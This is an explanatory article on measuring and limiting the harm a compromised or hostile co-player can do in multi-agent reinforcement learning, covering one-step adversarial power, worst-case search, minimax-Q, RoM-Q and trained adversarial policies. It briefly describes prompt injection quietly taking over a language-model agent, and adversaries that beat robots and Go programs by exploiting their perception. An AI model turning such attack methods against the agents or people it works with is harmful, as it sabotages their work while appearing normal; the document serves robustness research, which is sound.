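# Training an adversarial co-player to measure and limit the harm a partner can do in multi-agent reinforcement learning

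## What does it mean for a partner to harm an agent, and what is the worst case?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on the actions of all. Agents that learn a shared task together usually come to depend on one another. This does no harm while they all behave as they did in training, but a partner may later break down, fall under an attacker's control or acquire different aims. To measure how much an agent could lose, researchers can train an adversary that takes the partner's place and learns to push the agent's rewards as low as possible. They must first define the loss and decide how long the adversary may act.

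### Two cooks in one kitchen

Much of the later work reuses a test environment that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built from the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, cook them for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives both cooks a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact", which has an effect that depends on the tile in front of the cook.

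The formal model of such a kitchen is a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a stochastic game. It has players, states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward function for each player. In the kitchen, a state specifies where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. All players act at once, and their joint action and the current state determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The game is fully cooperative if all players receive the same reward, and zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. General-sum games put no restriction on how the rewards relate.

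A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Markov policy as one in which the action depends only on the current state and the step number. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onward if all players follow their current policies. In a cooking game, for example, a pot with two onions in it is worth much more if the other cook is about to add the third.

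The ego agent is the agent whose return is at stake. Every other agent is a co-player, or a partner if the task is shared. In game theory, a best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against a given set of co-player policies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others.

### What joint training leaves untested

In joint training, usually called self-play, both cooks learn at the same time from the same reward, and each policy adapts to the other. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun et al., 2025) notes that most successful methods of this kind assume agents reliably execute the actions their policies prescribe. During training, this assumption holds almost by construction. Once the two policies have settled into a routine, the partner hardly ever wanders off or puts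 the wrong thing in the pot. The ego agent's policy therefore receives almost no correction for the states where this has happened, and its value estimates there are unreliable.

Wrongly assuming that the other player will play optimally does less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst and picks the branch that guarantees it 3, then gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 if the human plays along, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. A partner's mistake hurts the agent more if the agent was relying on the partner not to make it.

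Researchers can measure this loss by pairing partners from separate training runs, a test called cross-play. In a small laser-tag level, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found an average combined return of 30.44 for policies that had learned together and 20.03 for mixed pairs, a loss of 34.2%, even though all the policies had trained under the same conditions. There was no such loss in two other games that required no coordination.

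Kitchens give the same picture. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten pairs of cooks in each of the five original layouts and then mixed them:

| Layout | Own partner | Stranger | Stranger, after training from mixed-pair states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
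| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Gessler and colleagues let mixed pairs play, saved every tenth state, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. Most of the loss disappeared, even though no cook ever trained with a stranger. So the original failures came mostly from unfamiliar situations and only partly from incompatible plans. A human player can easily create unfamiliar situations. When people left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen, the cooks trained by Carroll and colleagues would stand in a corner or repeatedly put down an onion and pick it up again.

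Coordination with strangers has since improved greatly. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote the cooks' policies as code and revised them after test games. In one of the harder new kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with strangers. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with strangers.

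But all of these partners are trying to make soup, so they differ only in the ways competent cooks differ, and they may well never take the really damaging actions. A good cross-play score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with a broken or hostile partner. To test that, researchers have to search for damaging actions deliberately and measure how much harm they do.

### Harm as a difference

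Harm is the return the ego agent loses when the partner deviates from its usual behavior. Measuring it requires comparing two futures from the same state, one in which the partner behaves as usual and one in which it deviates. The ego agent's final return alone is not enough, because a low return can have many causes, including a difficult task and an incompetent ego agent.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a measure they call 1-step adversarial power. Let i be the ego agent, j the co-player, s the current state and π the policies of all the players. Then

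**power(i, j | s, π) = ( r + E[Uᵢ(s′, π)] ) − min over aⱼ of ( r(aⱼ) + E[Uᵢ(s′(aⱼ), π)] )**

The first bracket is the ego agent's expected return if nobody deviates. It earns the reward r now, the game moves to the state s′, and Uᵢ is the return it can expect from there. The second bracket repeats the calculation with one change: for this step alone, the co-player takes the action aⱼ. That alters the immediate reward to r(aⱼ) and the next state to s′(aⱼ). From then on everybody, the co-player included, goes back to π. The minimum picks out the action that leaves the ego agent worst off, and the difference between the brackets is the most that the co-player could take from it by changing one action. (The printed definition leaves out the discount factor. In their algorithms, Li and Dennis multiply the value of the next state by γ.)

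The minimum is taken over single actions because a co-player cannot do more harm by randomising. A random choice gives the ego agent a weighted average of what the single actions would give it, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. If one action leaves the ego agent with 0 and another leaves it with 3, tossing a coin between them leaves it with 1.5 on average, so a co-player trying to do the most harm would always take the first. Power cannot be negative for the same reason, since the co-player's usual behaviour also gives the ego agent one of these averages.

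Power depends on the state as well as on the partner. The kitchen Li and Dennis designed for their experiments has two recipes, three onions or three tomatoes. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each has a distant private pot, and they share a nearer one in the middle. Ingredients can't be removed from a pot. Suppose the onion cook has begun a soup in the shared pot while the tomato cook stands beside it holding a tomato. The tomato cook can ruin the soup with a single "interact" action. If that would reduce the onion cook's expected future reward from 100 to 80, the tomato cook's power in this state is 20. When the tomato cook is at its private pot, it can't reach the onion cook's soup with a single action, so its power falls to the reward lost through a moment's delay.

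The value of the state after the deviation also depends on how well the ego agent recovers. A cook that discovers the ruined pot and walks to its private one loses one soup, while a cook that freezes in the corner may lose every later soup too. In the second case, the same act by the partner counts as much greater power. This dependence on recovery makes the second bracket hard to estimate because, as Li and Dennis note, the agent normally does not visit these states during training.

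### Two small games

Li and Dennis use one-step matrix games to show how the measure behaves. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | 2 plays X | 2 plays Y | 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 plays X** | 3, −10 | 3, −9 | 3, −8 |
| **1 plays Y** | 2, −10 | 2, −9 | 2, −8 |
| **1 plays Z** | 1, −10 | 1, −9 | 1, −8 |

Here player 2 is the ego agent. It does badly in every cell, but player 1 cannot affect its payoff, which is the same in every row of a given column. The expected return on policy therefore equals the minimum, and the difference is zero. In their text, Li and Dennis say that every action of the co-player reduces the ego agent's reward by 10, while the losses in the table are 10, 9 and 8. This does not change the result, because the losses vary only with player 2's choice of column.

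Li and Dennis call it counterintuitive to say that a co-player has no power when every action open to it does damage. They answer that power is relative. If a loss would follow from any action the co-player could take, it is inevitable, and the ego agent has nothing to guard against in the co-player's choice. They compare the problem to the difficulty of defining blame.

The second game, which they call Attack-Defense, gives the partner something to attack.

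| | 2 plays X | 2 plays Y | 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 plays X** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **1 plays Y** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **1 plays Z** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 is the ego agent. Two agents that care only about reward will both play X and get 3 each, and neither can do better by switching alone. But if player 2 switches to Z, player 1 gets 0, so the power of playing X is 3 − 0 = 3. Playing Y earns player 1 2 whatever player 2 does, so its power is 2 − 2 = 0. The ego agent can therefore make itself completely safe from player 2 by playing Y and giving up 1 unit of reward.

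The better choice between X and Y depends on how likely the attack is. If player 2 plays Z with probability q and X otherwise, then X earns 3(1 − q) on average and Y earns 2, so Y is better once q exceeds one third. Li and Dennis let the designer make this trade-off by setting a weight on power in the training objective.

Player 2 also has zero power over a player 1 that plays Z, because Z earns nothing in any column of the table. A low power figure is therefore good only if the agent also earns a decent return. Power also depends on what the co-player usually does, so a partner that already does as much harm as it can has zero power by this measure. For example, if player 2's learned policy were always to play Z, a player 1 that chose X would earn 0 both on policy and in the worst case.

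### A partner that is hostile throughout

One-step power assumes that the co-player returns to its usual policy after a single bad action. The other natural worst case drops the assumption and lets the co-player act against the ego agent from the first step to the last. The minimum then runs over whole policies:

**worst-case return = min over πⱼ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ′)**

Here πᵢ is the ego agent's fixed policy and πⱼ′ is any policy the co-player might follow. The whole-episode harm is the return with the usual partner minus this minimum.

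This search is far larger, because the co-player must now choose an action for every state rather than one action out of six. But if the ego agent's policy is fixed, the co-player still faces an ordinary single-agent learning task, in which the ego agent is part of the environment and the reward is the ego agent's reward with the sign reversed. The worst case is the best response in that task. Both *V-Learning* (2021) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) point out that a best response to fixed policies can always be deterministic, so here too the search can leave out randomised behaviour.

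Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a centrally controlled team in which a fixed but unknown group of members is compromised. At every step, the compromised members may replace their own parts of the planned joint action. Sun and Wang define the policy's security value as the lowest expected return these members can force. They prove that some deterministic Markov attack achieves this minimum if the team's policy is Markov, the attackers see the plan before they act, and no budget limits their interference across steps. Under these conditions, attackers cannot do more damage by remembering earlier steps or randomizing their actions.

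Each of those conditions matters. If a team's behaviour depends on the history of play, the most damaging attack may have to depend on it too. And if the attackers must commit before they see the plan, the team may gain by randomising. For example, a saboteur can't be sure which pot to target if the cook chooses one at random, but randomising doesn't help if the saboteur can see which pot it will be.

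Whole-episode harm, measured from a given state, is never smaller than one-step power in that state, because an unconstrained co-player could always make the one bad move and then act normally. It can be much larger. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a dish alone, and self-play pairs earn about 199, or roughly ten soups. A partner that idles for the whole episode prevents all ten, while one that idles for a single step delays the schedule by one step, which loses at most one soup if the ego agent continues as normal afterwards.

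Adding up a partner's one-step power along an episode does not measure its power over the whole episode. For example, suppose a partner can trap the ego agent in a dead end only by taking two wrong steps in a row, and its usual policy walks straight back after one. Its one-step power is close to zero in every state that normal play visits, even though its power over the whole episode is total. Li and Dennis leave deviations over several steps to future work.

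Experience with a partner does not by itself reveal the worst case. Sun and Wang construct two one-step problems that produce identical public records under the same attack, although no single policy is safe in both. A learner that sees only planned actions, rewards and states can go indefinitely without losing anything to the attack it faces, yet still be highly vulnerable to one it has not faced.

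### Which failures each version describes

Li and Dennis say that limiting power should address system failure, adversarial attack, and changes in a co-player's incentives together. They argue, correctly, that the cause of a deviation does not matter, since the loss to the ego agent is the same. But the three kinds of deviation differ in how long they last, so the two worst cases do not cover them equally well.

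One-step power fits a one-off slip, such as a dropped item, a misread sensor, a random exploratory action, or a command that is corrupted once. It may also fit a serious accident if one action can cause it. Many faults last longer. Mguni and colleagues consider industrial robots that work closely together, and machines in which a separate agent controls each joint, where a failed component stays failed. They distinguish random faults, which represent broken actuators and sensors, from worst-case ones. In the Attack-Defense game, the player of X gets 2 on average when its partner acts at random, and 0 when its partner is malicious. The worst case is therefore an upper limit on the harm from a plain malfunction, and may be well above the harm that usually occurs.

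A takeover is the most literal case of the whole-episode minimum. Sun and Wang give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects an agent built on a language model. The compromised agent keeps working and looks normal to its teammates, and the attacker need not stop after one action.

A change of incentives also persists, but a partner with new aims is seldom trying to hurt anyone. It pursues its own reward, and the ego agent's loss is a side effect. In Attack-Defense, player 2 gives up 3 of its own payoff when it answers X with Z, so a partner would do this only if its aims had changed so much that it no longer valued those payoffs. The minimum over policies covers that possibility, but it also covers many policies that no plausible partner would choose.

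## How does exhaustive search find the worst action, and when does it become too costly?

One-step power and whole-episode harm are both defined by a minimum, and the simplest way to find a minimum is to try every option and keep the lowest result. In a small game, this is practical for single actions and gives researchers a reference value for checking faster methods.

### One state, six branches

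Take the state described earlier in the two-recipe kitchen, where the tomato cook is in a position to ruin the onion cook's soup. To find the tomato cook's power over the onion cook, a researcher would:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator, including anything the cooks remember.
2. Let both cooks follow their usual policies to the end of the episode, and record the onion cook's return.
3. Restore the saved state and make the tomato cook take one of its six actions, while the onion cook acts as usual.
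4. Return the tomato cook to its usual policy from the next step on, play to the end, and record the onion cook's return again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other five actions, then subtract the lowest of the six returns from the return in step 2.

Step 3 needs a simulator that can go back to a chosen state, because researchers can't return a real factory robot six times to the exact moment before its partner dropped a part. Li and Dennis rely on such a simulator, and suggest that researchers might in future learn a simulator instead. Records of ordinary play can't replace it because they contain only what followed the action the partner actually took.

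Step 4 is a full rollout, a simulated run to the end of the episode. It shows what the ego agent does after the deviation, including whether it recovers, whereas the value function is unreliable in unfamiliar states.

If the policies or the environment involve chance, though, rollouts are noisy, and each branch may need many of them. The noise also makes the search overestimate the partner's power, because it keeps the action with the lowest estimated return, and that estimate is often low by chance. Even a partner whose actions make no difference would seem to have some power. Averaging over more rollouts reduces this error. Li and Dennis mostly avoided it because their trained cooks had become nearly deterministic and they removed the remaining randomness before running the rollouts.

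### The bill for one episode

An episode in Li and Dennis's kitchen lasts 105 steps, so testing six actions at every step takes up to 630 continuations. (If the partner's usual policy is deterministic, one of the six branches is normal play and needs no separate run.) A continuation from the first step runs for 105 steps and one from the last step runs for one, so the total is 6 × (105 + 104 + … + 1) = 33,390 simulated steps. Averaging 20 rollouts per branch would raise the total to about 668,000.

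The search is practical for a single episode. Simulators such as the one McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) present in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* can use graphics hardware to run many copies of an environment in parallel. But training takes millions of steps, and the search would multiply the computation needed for each one. Li and Dennis call their exhaustive check "extremely slow" and ran it only once every several hundred training iterations. They also tried replacing the value function with full rollouts during training. Given the same time as their other experiments, this version completed only 2 million steps and finished with a task reward of zero.

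With a value function, each branch needs only one simulated step, which reduces the total for the episode from 33,390 simulated steps to 630, but errors in the value function then affect the search.

The number of branches grows quickly once more than one action can change:

| Who deviates, and for how long | Options to try from one state |
|---|---|
| One co-player, one step | 6 |
| Three co-players together, one step | 6³ = 216 |
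| One co-player, five steps | 6⁵ = 7,776 |
| Three co-players together, five steps | 216⁵, about 470 billion |
| One co-player, a whole episode | 6¹⁰⁵, about 5 × 10⁸¹ |

Exhaustive search cannot try every value of a continuous action, such as the force a motor applies. A researcher can test a grid of values, but ten settings for each of seven joints make 10 million combinations, and the worst action may lie between the grid points. For large or continuous action sets, Li and Dennis instead train an adversary to propose the action.

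### The worst whole episode without listing sequences

It is a common mistake to conclude from the last row of the table that nobody can calculate the worst whole-episode policy exactly. If the ego agent's policy is fixed and Markov, and the rules of the environment are known, dynamic programming finds it without listing a single sequence. Let Wₜ(s) be the lowest expected return the co-player can force on the ego agent from state s with t steps left. Then W₀(s) = 0 and

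**Wₜ(s) = min over aⱼ of E[ r + γWₜ₋₁(s′) ]**

The expectation is over the ego agent's choice of action and any randomness in the environment. The calculation starts at the last step and finds the most damaging action in every state. It then moves back one step and does the same, counting the damage still to come. This catches the two-step trap that one-step power misses. The state after the first wrong step gets a low value because the second can be taken from there, so the first step also counts as damaging.

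The method takes little compute because future harm depends only on the current state and the time left, so all sequences that reach the same state at the same step share one calculation. A game with 10,000 states, six actions and 105 steps needs 6.3 million evaluations. The method also finds a policy, which is better than finding the most harmful fixed sequence of actions because a policy can respond to chance events.

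The main obstacle to exhaustive search is the number of states. For a version of the game with chopping boards, *Ask more, know better* (2023) puts it at 8.3 × 10¹² for common kitchens on a 5 × 4 grid and about 10²² for a larger one. Storing one four-byte number for each state of the smaller kitchen would take 33 terabytes, and the calculation needs a new set of numbers for every step. Even a single cooking pot has 200 possible conditions, according to *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from ten ingredient combinations and 20 timer values. The state totals probably include many arrangements that never occur in play, but a program would have to identify those before it could skip them.

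The other obstacle is that the model may be unknown. Dynamic programming needs the probability of every next state, which depends on the ego agent's reply as well as on the environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who can watch a victim's actions but cannot look inside its policy. Even if this attacker knows every rule of the game, it cannot work out what its own move will lead to, so it has to learn from experience. Developers testing their own agent have an advantage because they can query its policy in any state.

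### When the adversary cannot see everything

So far the adversary has seen the whole state, but a partner with a limited view has to act on the history of what it has seen and done. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) notes that, when the other agents' policies are fixed, a single such adversary faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a single-agent task with hidden information. Several adversaries face a harder, decentralised version in which each acts on its own history. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) makes a similar reduction for attacks on teams in competitive games.

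The number of possible histories grows much faster than the number of states. If a partner could see just one of two things at each step, 105 steps would allow about 4 × 10³¹ histories. A tester can avoid searching over histories by letting the adversary see the full state, which gives an upper limit on the harm that a partner with a narrower view could do. If the ego agent has a memory, the state must include that memory.

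Exact worst-case opponents can still be calculated for some sizeable games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that does this for five two-player games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The largest game has 29 billion states, which group into 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. Each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. *NashDreamer* (2026) queried trained agents' networks in every such situation in one of these games, then used the software to evaluate the agents. But four of the five games use a nine-cell board, so they end long before a 105-step kitchen episode would.

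### Search inside learning: minimax-Q

All of these methods test an agent that has finished learning. An agent can also search for the worst action while it learns, so that it prepares for that action. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this for two-player zero-sum games by changing Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with the estimated return of every action in every state. His version, minimax-Q, has an entry Q(s, a, o) for each combination of the state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. The value of a state is

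**V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)**

where π is a probability distribution over the agent's actions. The inner minimum is again an exhaustive search, but it compares table entries, so there is no simulator to reset. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a, o) part of the way toward r + γV(s′).

Finding the outer maximum requires solving a small optimisation problem called a linear program, because the safest choice may be random, as with the cook who chooses at random so that a saboteur can't predict which pot to target. Littman acknowledged that solving one at every learning step takes a lot of computation. Games in which the players take turns don't require a linear program.

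He tested the method on a two-player soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. The game has just 760 positions, because one player can be on any of 20 squares, the other on any of the remaining 19, and either can have the ball. He trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze them and used ordinary Q-learning to train a new "challenger" against each one. The table gives the percentage of games each policy won.

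| Method and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-written policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy that did best against the two ordinary opponents did not win a single game against an opponent trained to beat it. Littman attributes this largely to the policy being deterministic, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies did far better but still won fewer than half their games, whereas an optimal policy would have won half. A million training steps were therefore not enough to learn an optimal policy, even in a game with only 760 positions.

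In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman says that he could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but that he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out conditions that guarantee it. He also accepts the criticism that if an opponent keeps play within a few states during training, the agent does not learn the table entries for the other states and may do very badly in them.

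### Choosing whom to attack: RoM-Q

Minimax-Q assumes that the other player is always an enemy, which makes no sense in a team. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, adapted it to a team in which an attacker may take over any K of the N members. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, searches for the worst group as well as for its worst actions:

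**V(s) = min over C of max over π of min over a_C of Σ π(a) Q(s, a_C, a)**

C is a group of K agents, a_C is their joint action, and π is the policy of the remaining agents, whose joint action is a. RoM-Q solves one linear program for each possible group C and keeps the lowest value. The attacks occur only in this calculation, not in the training episodes.

Nisioti and colleagues tested Q-learning, minimax-Q and RoM-Q on a network of two computers that share work. Each computer can hold up to three tasks, and at every step a new one arrives with probability one half. A computer may execute a task, pass one to its neighbour, do both or do neither. Executing a task and passing one on each carry a penalty. Each computer receives a reward of 8 per step as long as it does not overflow, and a penalty of 100 if it does. They trained each algorithm for a million steps in each of 40 trials, then let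 an attacker control one of the computers with varying probability.

Without attacks, all three methods avoided overflows. Q-learning earned slightly more reward than the others because it let tasks pile up instead of incurring the penalty for executing them. This left it close to overflowing, and its reward fell sharply once the probability of attack at each step exceeded 0.1. RoM-Q executed tasks more often and earned the most reward against every attack tested. When the attacker was present at every step, RoM-Q still mostly avoided overflows, while minimax-Q overflowed noticeably more often.

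This evidence is encouraging but thin. With two computers and one attacker, there were only two possible targets. The attacker also picked the worst move for the current step from a learned table, without planning ahead. The network has only 16 combinations of loads short of overflow, so dynamic programming could have found the exact worst attack for comparison.

Tables like these soon become too large. With two cooks and six actions each, the table for the smaller kitchen would need 36 entries per state, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ in all, and the learner has to visit each one repeatedly. RoM-Q also has to consider every possible group of attackers. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attackers from 20 agents, and RoM-Q solves a linear program for each at every learning step. Nisioti and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation and suggest checking only a sample of the groups.

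There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 attackers from 1,000 agents. Li, Mao and colleagues prove in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that finding the worst group is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They instead build the group one agent at a time, using a learned estimate of how much each addition would hurt the team. Doing this greedily, by adding the agent with the highest estimated harm at each step, takes fewer than 100,000 evaluations to choose 100 attackers from 1,000 agents. In tests with up to 400 agents, their greedy and learned selection methods beat five alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. In a simulated battle with 18 attackers among 144 agents, the team scored 731 when the attackers were chosen at random and 505 when they were chosen by the learned method. Nobody knows how close these groups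 come to the worst possible ones, because there are too many groups to check at that size.

Neural networks can also replace the value table. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Nash-DQN-Exploiter, which trains one network to estimate the values of a zero-sum game and a second, the exploiter, to estimate how well the current policy would do against an opponent's best response.

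## How is an adversary trained to minimise the ego agent's reward?

An adversary is a policy, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in the state and gives each of the co-player's actions a probability. Training shifts probability towards the actions that most reduce the ego agent's reward. The adversary applies what it has learned to later states, whereas exhaustive search starts again in each one. Even after finding a thousand times that a tomato ruins an onion soup, the search still tries all six actions the next time the tomato cook stands beside the pot. Some adversaries act for a single step and estimate one-step power, while others replace the co-player for the whole episode.

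### An adversary with a single move

Li and Dennis put the adversary in the co-player's place in some state s. It takes one action while the ego agent acts as usual, and then its episode ends. Its reward is

**V(s) − r − γV(s′)**

V is the ego agent's critic, or learned value function. As before, r is the ego agent's reward for this step and s′ is the next state. The sum r + γV(s′) estimates the ego agent's return after the deviation, so the adversary gets a higher reward when it makes that sum smaller.

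V(s) is the critic's estimate from before the move. Subtracting it from the outcome can't change which action is best, because V(s) is the same for every action, but it removes a lot of noise. The ego agent can expect far more reward in a kitchen with most of the episode left than in one with five steps left. Without V(s), that difference would be much larger than the effect of anything the adversary can do in one step.

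With this subtraction and an accurate critic, the adversary's reward is zero on average when it follows the co-player's usual behaviour. For any other action, its expected reward is the amount by which that action lowers the ego agent's return. The highest expected reward the adversary can reach therefore equals the one-step power.

Using the critic's estimate instead of a full rollout saves time and reduces noise, especially early in training, when both cooks still act erratically. But the critic then has to estimate the value of states that normal play rarely produces, such as a kitchen with a ruined pot.

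Li and Dennis therefore start training from randomised states. The ego agent practises in kitchens where something has already gone wrong, so it learns to recover and its critic learns the value of those states. Random starts also speed up ordinary learning. A cook must get a long sequence of actions right before it receives any reward, but if some episodes begin with a soup almost ready, it can learn the last steps first. However, random starts make the starting value vary even more, which makes the V(s) term more useful.

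Each agent needs a separate adversary for every co-player, because the most harmful action depends on which co-player the adversary controls and which agent's return it is trained to lower. For example, the onion cook and the tomato cook can reach different counters, and the "interact" action has different effects for each. N agents therefore need N(N − 1) adversaries, which is 2 for two cooks, 12 for four agents and 380 for twenty. If all agents receive the same reward, as in the kitchens, adversaries that control the same co-player have the same goal, so one per co-player might be enough.

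The training loop alternates between the agents and their adversaries:

1. Let the agents play, and update each agent's policy and critic.
2. From many different states, let an adversary replace one co-player for one step, and record V(s) − r − γV(s′).
3. Update the adversary on these rewards, leaving the ego agent's policy and critic alone.
4. Repeat for the other adversaries, then go back to step 1.

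Li and Dennis use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for all the updates. This standard method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and discourages large changes to the policy from any single batch of experience.

The printed algorithms depart from the definition of power in one detail. The definition uses the task return alone, but the ego agent's critic learns from whatever reward the agent trains on, which in one of the two methods includes a penalty for power. In that method, the adversary therefore lowers the penalised return instead of the task return. The difference between the two returns grows with the weight on the penalty.

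### One update in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the tomato cook stands beside the shared pot, where the onion cook has begun a soup. The critic's value for this state is 54. The last row shows a different state, near the end of the episode, when little reward is left to lose.

| State | Co-player's action | r | V(s′) | −r − γV(s′) | V(s) − r − γV(s′) |
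|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the pot, V(s) = 54 | Walks on to its own pot, as usual | 0 | 60 | −54 | 0 |
| Beside the pot, V(s) = 54 | Waits or walks the wrong way (four actions) | 0 | 58 | −52.2 | 1.8 |
| Beside the pot, V(s) = 54 | Puts the tomato in the soup | 0 | 40 | −36 | 18 |
| Near the end, V(s) = 9 | Walks on, as usual | 0 | 10 | −9 | 0 |

The actions beside the pot rank in the same order in both reward columns, with 18 points between the best and the worst. But without V(s), the adversary gets −36 for ruining a soup and −9 for doing nothing harmful near the end. A network that can't yet distinguish the two situations would learn that the harmless action is better.

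Suppose the adversary still chooses among the six actions at random. Its average reward beside the pot is (0 + 4 × 1.8 + 18) / 6 = 4.2. It tries the tomato and gets 18, which is 13.8 more than average. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A plain policy-gradient update with a step size of 0.1 raises the tomato's score by 0.1 × 13.8 × 5/6 = 1.15 and lowers each of the other five by 0.1 × 13.8 × 1/6 = 0.23. The probability of ruining the soup rises from 17% to 44%. PPO would spread this change over several batches.

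If the critic had not been trained on states with a ruined pot and still valued the next state at 60, the adversary would get a reward of 0 for its most damaging action, so training would not reinforce it.

### An adversary for the whole episode

The one-step adversary can use the ego agent's critic because the critic's value estimates are for a co-player that behaves normally from the next step on. Those estimates don't hold for an adversary that stays in control, so it has to learn its own estimate of how much harm it can still do from each state.

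While the ego agent's policy stays frozen, this is the single-agent task described earlier. The designer folds the ego agent into the rules of the environment:

**P̃(s′ | s, aⱼ) = Σ over aᵢ of πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ)**

P gives the probabilities of the next state in the original game, and P̃ gives the probabilities the adversary faces, averaged over the ego agent's possible actions. Any single-agent learning algorithm can then train the adversary, using the negative of the ego agent's reward as the adversary's reward.

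Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that the contest between attacker and victim is zero-sum, whatever the two agents' previous relationship. Training the attacker makes no use of the partner's original reward, even if the agents were built to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues also give the attacker only partial control. At each step, the co-player follows the adversary with probability ε, which they call the attack budget, and its usual policy otherwise. They prove that if each reward lies between 0 and 1, the ego agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². They acknowledge that this guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100, and the bound exceeds 100 once the adversary controls more than one step in 200.

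### Robots that win by falling over

In the best-known demonstration of this design, Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in two-player games. In these games, a runner tries to get past a blocker, two robots wrestle, or one robot takes a penalty kick against another. The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores. The whole experiment used more compute, because Gleave and colleagues first tried 100 random combinations of training settings and then kept the best of five runs for each victim.

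In the runner's game, the adversary won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner that always saw its opponent in a typical starting position. The table gives the percentage of matches the blocker won.

| | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
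|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47 | 78 |
| Adversary | 86 | 1 |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a competent opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning almost entirely through what the runner saw, rather than by physically obstructing it. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone was not enough. Training had found particular postures that the runner's network handled badly.

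The adversary was less successful at wrestling. A humanoid wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary self-play opponents did, so training had not found the most harmful opponent in those cases. Adversaries also did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant has fewer joints that the adversary can position to confuse its victim.

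After further training against the adversary, the runner lost only about 10% of the time. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it.

Later work found the same weakness in much stronger players. *SUB-PLAY* recounts that adversaries trained against superhuman Go programs beat them in over 77% of games but lose to ordinary amateurs. An adversary's skill is specific to its target, so a high win rate is weak evidence that it plays well in general or would beat another agent.

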